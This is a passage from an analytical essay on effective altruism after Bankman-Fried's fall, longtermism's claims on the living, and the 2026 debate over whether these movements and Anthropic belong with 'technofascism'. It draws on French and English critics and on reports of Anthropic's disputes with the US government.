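Bankman-Fried had given away much less than his reputation suggested. According to the Seven Pillars Institute's *Effective Altruism After Sam Bankman-Fried*, he had donated 25 million dollars before the collapse, or 0.1 per cent of his fortune, and said that he would eventually give at least 900 times as much. The institute compares that promise, worth at least 22.5 billion dollars, with the 1.5 billion that it credits to the 3,500 members of Giving What We Can, a fifteenth of the amount. He faced little criticism for giving so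 little. If a fortune is growing quickly, it can make sense to wait and donate more later, and an observer can't easily tell a patient donor from one who will never give.

Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, quotes a pseudonymous critic, Sven Rone, who warned in September 2022, before FTX collapsed, that depending on very rich donors like Bankman-Fried could conflict with the movement's mission. *Time* magazine reported after the collapse that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, about his conduct years earlier. Táíwò and Stein fear that the movement will end up as a "lab and playground for wealthy donors", a criticism that does not depend on the theft at FTX.

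Torres goes further and says that effective altruism "produced" Bankman-Fried. The lunch with MacAskill is poor evidence for this, since many students heard the same advice and did not commit fraud. Bankman-Fried's moral beliefs matter more. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in that view.

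Bankman-Fried had also been open about his attitude to risk. In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would take a hypothetical bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would take it and keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so someone who cares only about expected value never has a reason to stop. After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22 per cent, but the chance that the world still exists is about one in 840. FTX's customers were exposed to a similar gamble without being asked.

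MacAskill replied on the day of the bankruptcy that if Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, he had abandoned the movement's principles. He pointed out that effective altruists, himself included, had argued in print against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. The record supports him, since his definition of effective altruism leaves room for people who believe in rights, and 80,000 Hours warned readers against harmful careers. But these warnings did little to restrain a donor who rejected them in principle, and MacAskill's reply doesn't explain why the movement's leaders trusted Bankman-Fried for so long.

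MacAskill returned to the subject on Sam Harris's podcast in 2024. In the transcript, Swell AI's *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, Harris tells listeners that the two of them will struggle to understand Bankman-Fried's mind. In messages that Vox published shortly after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried agreed that his talk of ethics had largely been a front, but he later said he had meant the things companies do to look good. His case counts against maximising expected value without any other rules if he was sincere, and shows how easily a rich man could buy moral credit from a movement that prides itself on checking evidence if he was pretending. Ellison's testimony makes it more likely that he was sincere, but both readings could be partly true.

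### Whether longtermism neglects the living

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks longtermism does harm even when nobody breaks the law. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) calls it the main ideological instrument of the big AI companies. She thinks it encourages people to play down the industry's present harms and environmental damage by presenting AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project. She quotes Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy."

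Hadjadji also worries about present harms, but in the interview she doesn't blame them on excessive concern for the future. She says when a data centre opens in the United States, electricity prices rise and households pay. She calls the drive to pump all the oil and gas short-termist, because its supporters ignore the damage and assume technology will deal with problems as they arise. MacAskill, who counts emitting greenhouse gases among the clearest ways to harm future people, could agree. Tesquet complains that technology magnates have a near-monopoly on the future while everyone else is preoccupied with Trump's latest outrage. Both want the public to think about the future more, and Hadjadji wants the left to have utopias of its own again.

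Longtermists can answer the charge of neglect with MacAskill's point that their priorities mostly help people alive today too, and add that effective altruists never stopped paying for bednets. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott observe that critics have widely disparaged the movement's philosophy, but researchers have seldom studied its practice. They compare three areas of work, including neglected tropical diseases, which afflict poor people now.

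This answer is good but incomplete, because a dollar spent on AI safety can't also be spent on bednets. For a rough comparison, suppose a charity can save a life for 5,000 dollars, which is close to common estimates for bednets. A billion dollars then saves 200,000 people. Spending the same billion on preventing extinction would save as many of the eight billion people alive today, on average, if it lowered the risk by one in 40,000. A project that achieved this would be worth funding even for someone who cares nothing about future generations. If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, a reduction of one in 50 billion is enough.

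Between those two thresholds, longtermism takes money from people who would otherwise have lived. A strong longtermist has to accept and defend this, while MacAskill's weaker version allows a donor to refuse to do so. The size of the gap also depends on how long humanity will last, which is disputed. If the risk of extinction stays at one in six per century, as in the example based on Thorstad's objection, only about five billion future lives are at stake. Counting them lowers the threshold only from one in 40,000 to one in 65,000, so longtermists and everyone else would fund nearly the same projects.

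## Whether these movements belong with technofascism: the debate in 2026

The criticism that donors neglect living people for the sake of the far future applies whoever is president. Technofascism is a charge about political power, so it needs different evidence about what people in these movements think of democracy and what they do with or for the Trump administration.

### From Hoppe to the White House

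In their interview, Hadjadji and Tesquet discuss the two halves of their definition, authoritarian libertarianism and a fascistic exercise of power. Tesquet traces the first to the 1980s and 1990s, when American libertarians, who were politically marginal and needed allies, found them among the paleoconservatives on the right of the Republican Party. This alliance produced paleolibertarianism, which took a hierarchical, even segregationist, view of society. Tesquet's clearest example is the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, whose *Democracy: The God That Failed* (2001) argues for a return to something like monarchy. Hoppe also thought a libertarian order would have to physically exclude people with "alternative lifestyles", including environmentalists, communists and homosexuals.

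Hoppe influenced Yarvin, and *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* (Durand Folco, 2026) describes what followed. In 2007 Yarvin began arguing, under the name Mencius Moldbug, that a competent king should run the state as a chief executive runs a company. Thiel, who said in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, gave Yarvin money. Thiel also paid for much of Vance's winning campaign in 2022, and Vance has acknowledged Yarvin's influence. In 2012 Yarvin proposed a programme called RAGE ("Retire All Government Employees"). Durand Folco thinks the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk ran from January to May 2025, began to carry it out.

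This is good evidence about three or four powerful men, but weaker evidence about their industry. Tesquet says the technology elite was already libertarian, so when paleolibertarianism took over the American libertarian movement, it became the elite's centre of gravity "almost mechanically". That doesn't follow, because an executive can dislike taxes without knowing what the Mises Institute was publishing.

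Hadjadji treats the fascism in "technofascism" as a process that can start again in new forms, so the word can apply even if nobody calls themselves a fascist. Historians of fascism have defended similar views, though it is hard to rule out a process with no fixed endpoint.

Gebru and Torres trace a different lineage, which runs from Julian Huxley through the extropians to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI companies, and does not include Hoppe. Thiel connects the two lineages because he funded both Yarvin and the rationalists.

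Longtermists are hard to place in Tesquet's line because MacAskill fears AI could make a dictatorship permanent, and the all-powerful ruler Yarvin proposes resembles that dictatorship. Effective altruism does resemble technofascism in one respect, since its members trust calculation more than majority opinion and a few rich donors supply much of its money. But a foundation can ignore public opinion when it buys bednets without trying to abolish elections.

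### Whether ideology is a veil

Tesquet calls the present an eschatological moment and thinks that when these men foretell the end of the world, they are often thinking of their own end. Hadjadji answers with what she calls a more Marxist reading, that too much attention to ideology hides a fairly ordinary pursuit of money. In her view, Thiel's biblical references distract from the companies he has invested in, above all Palantir, whose surveillance software is now used at almost every level of the US government. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also want their share of the defence budget. She wants the left to concentrate on what these companies will leave behind, such as data centres, mines and privatised infrastructure.

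Tesquet partly agrees with her. He observes that the public discusses Thiel's seminars on the Antichrist more than his investments in uranium enrichment, which could help power AI. He agrees with Verdier that Thiel's portfolio can be read as a political manifesto.

Hadjadji's argument fits Palantir, which built its early business selling to intelligence agencies, but it is overstated for the other companies. She calls defence their main source of growth, but Google grows mostly by selling advertising and cloud computing. Verdier also pointed out to her that the ideology mobilises masses of people, which matters even if the people who devised it only want contracts.

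Gebru and Torres explain the race to AGI largely by belief. Profit can't explain why Legg and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, when there was no market for AGI and little prospect of one. Belief can, because people who expected a singularity had a reason to start anyway. But the race also requires money for data centres. Anthropic raised a record 81.3 billion dollars when it went public in November 2026, and another 26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its large investors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can seek a return without believing in a posthuman future.

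The two accounts can be combined. Belief helps explain why some people set out to build AGI before it was profitable, and money explains why the effort grew so large and who now controls it. The accounts conflict only if "veil" means that the companies would have acted the same way without the beliefs. Looking for a company that lost money by acting on its stated beliefs would test this.

### Enemies in common

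Transhumanists, Catholic traditionalists and nationalist voters are unlikely allies, but Hadjadji and Tesquet argue that they are united by their opposition to democratic institutions, international law, multilateralism and positive law (law made by people, as opposed to natural law). Tesquet's model is *Behemoth*, Franz Neumann's study of Nazi Germany, which describes competing factions whose coexistence the Führer organised. In Tesquet's version, Vance mediates between technological capitalism and religion.

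This is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, since many coalitions have governed with less in common. It also provides a test of whether effective altruists belong to this one, and most of them don't meet it. Preventing pandemics requires governments to share information and coordinate. Yudkowsky's proposed treaty against AI development would give states far more power over technology companies than they have now. Transhumanist goals such as brain uploading are also compatible with wanting a stronger United Nations.

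Durand Folco, who teaches at Saint Paul University in Ottawa, cites *Apocalypse Nerds* as one of the works that have deepened the concept of technofascism, but he disagrees about what holds the coalition together. He argues that it could not exist without a common political vision or a shared story. He names two ideologies, paleoconservatism among Trump's populist supporters and a "neoreactionary accelerationism" in Silicon Valley, which he traces to Yarvin and the British philosopher Nick Land. He calls them complementary, but paleoconservatives want tariffs and traditional values, while Land wants technology and capital to accelerate without restraint. Their most obvious common ground is hostility to liberal democracy, so his account still points to a shared enemy.

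He is more persuasive about the TESCREAL movements. He accepts Gebru and Torres's grouping and says that its transhumanist and longtermist vision is still present, but that a more radical and anti-democratic ideology soon overtook it. He must mean that this ideology became more influential, because Yarvin was blogging four years before anyone chose the name "effective altruism". If he is right, the grouping is more useful for explaining how the AI companies began than for explaining Trump's second term.

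Missika objected in the interview that Thiel and Andreessen are in a minority in Silicon Valley, and that the other bosses joined Trump out of pragmatism and would adapt just as readily to the Democrats. Tesquet replied that nationalists such as Steve Bannon suspect the same thing, and see the public loyalty of Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg as a token gesture. But they see Thiel as one of the movement's thinkers, and David Sacks, who handled AI and cryptocurrency for the administration, as committed for the long term.

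This reply concedes most of the objection, since it describes Trump's other supporters as doubting much of the bosses' sincerity. That is a problem for Tesquet's claim about the elite's centre of gravity, but it fits Hadjadji's account, which predicts that people will change sides to protect their business.

### Andreessen's manifesto and the quarrel with Anthropic

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology and lists "existential risk" among its names, alongside sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety. He also wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives. He honours Land and Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, but treats existential risk, longtermism's central concept, as an enemy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he and the longtermists are on the same side.

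This alone doesn't settle the matter, because Neumann's factions hated each other too. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic is stronger evidence. According to the legal forum Just Security, the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk in February 2026. The quarrel began when Anthropic tried to put guardrails around the Pentagon's use of its models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

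Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called this the first time the United States had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks this turned a supposedly voluntary framework into de facto licensing. In October the government still hadn't published that framework, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

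The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports two competing explanations for the government's order in June. Some people say Anthropic had shared a powerful version of Mythos with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, which would make the order a security dispute that reveals little about ideology. Others see the order as a continuation of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. If they are right, the administration was punishing a company for limiting what the armed forces could do with its product, and Anthropic looks more like a target of the power that Hadjadji and Tesquet describe than a part of it.

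There is also some evidence of convergence. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic had recently lost its best products for three weeks, so it had good reason to sign even without shared beliefs. The quarrel continued after the signing, and in October the Pentagon official Emil Michael ruled out Anthropic's return, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

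Anthropic's defenders have more difficulty with an older deal, made in November 2024, in which it joined with Palantir to supply its models to American intelligence and defence agencies. Tesquet considers Palantir the model of a technofascist structure, because the state hands it the work of identifying targets and threats. Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon over the terms of use. Hadjadji's account explains why Anthropic wanted the business, but it less easily explains the guardrails, since a company that cared only about defence contracts would have dropped them. Anthropic may have calculated that a reputation for caution among its other customers was worth more than those contracts, but then its beliefs, or at least its customers' beliefs, were affecting what it did.

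### How far Anthropic belongs to effective altruism

Anthropic's quarrels are evidence about effective altruists only if the company is in some sense part of their movement. Torres thinks it is "basically an EA organization", describes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the very first effective altruists, and expects its stock market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars.

The company's early history supports part of this. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community and that many were effective altruists. Puel adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps govern Anthropic and that a Public Benefit Fund is due to receive 5 per cent of its shares. In *With Anthropic’s IPO,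 Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026), Shultz complains that the listing has enriched employees who are effective altruists, are hiding that they are, or are at least curious about the movement, though the last two categories could include almost anyone.

Anthropic's leaders distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, told *Wired* that she was no expert on the movement, didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement wasn't a theme there. These answers understate the company's ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of its main philanthropic organisations and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The label had also become embarrassing after the fall of Bankman-Fried,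 who had invested in Anthropic.

Daniela Amodei has compared Anthropic's relationship with effective altruism to overlapping with a political ideology without belonging to a party. That seems about right for a company that now has more than 5,000 employees. The description "basically an EA organization" fit Anthropic better in 2021 than it does in 2026.

People who share the fears of Anthropic's founders are also divided over the company. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. One of them was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Worry about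 extinction led some people to found an AI company and others to protest against it, so that worry is weak evidence of whether someone supports authoritarian government.

### Objections to the word in French

The artist Grégory Chatonsky criticises the term "technofascism" in *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*. He grants that it correctly describes some surface events, such as billionaires supporting an authoritarian president, but thinks it treats technology as a neutral tool in the service of a fascism that already existed. He proposes "vectofascism" instead, after the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that computers use to represent people and content. Twentieth-century fascists gathered uniform crowds in front of one spectacle, whereas a social network now gives each user a different feed, calibrated to provoke a reaction, and can mobilise people who have never met.

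Chatonsky doesn't name *Apocalypse Nerds*, and his objection only partly applies to it. Hadjadji says that technological tools recompose historical fascism, and Tesquet thinks Palantir sells the state a way of seeing the world, so neither treats technology as neutral. Chatonsky is right that a recommendation algorithm changes how propaganda works. He is less convincing when he reads Thiel's 2009 remark about freedom and democracy as a relation between variables in an optimisation problem, with democracy as a constraint to remove. The remark makes sense as a political opinion, one that critics of democracy held long before computers.

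The sociologist Irénée Régnauld accepts the term "technofascism". In *La sommation technologique* (La Fabrique, 2026) he cites Hadjadji and Tesquet for it, and recalls that French opponents of nuclear power denounced "electro-fascism" in the 1970s. But he thinks the attention to Trump, Musk and Thiel lets the French believe the problem comes from elsewhere, when the same reactionary temptation has support in France, from the "extreme centre" to the far right. Tesquet can answer that he discusses Stérin's political projects and the far-right politician Sarah Knafo's imitation of American methods. Like Missika, Régnauld also warns that the technology sector is not ideologically homogeneous.

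Régnauld also criticises his own side. He objects to critics of AI who see a halt or a moratorium as the only solution and don't challenge the capitalist order that plans and pays for AI. The historians Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026) have answered him in *Qu’est-ce que la technocritique ?* by stressing the material side of technologies. Régnauld's objection would apply to many campaigners against extinction from AI, who want governments to stop the most dangerous research but don't particularly object to private ownership. The objection gives the left a reason to disagree with these campaigners without calling them fascists.
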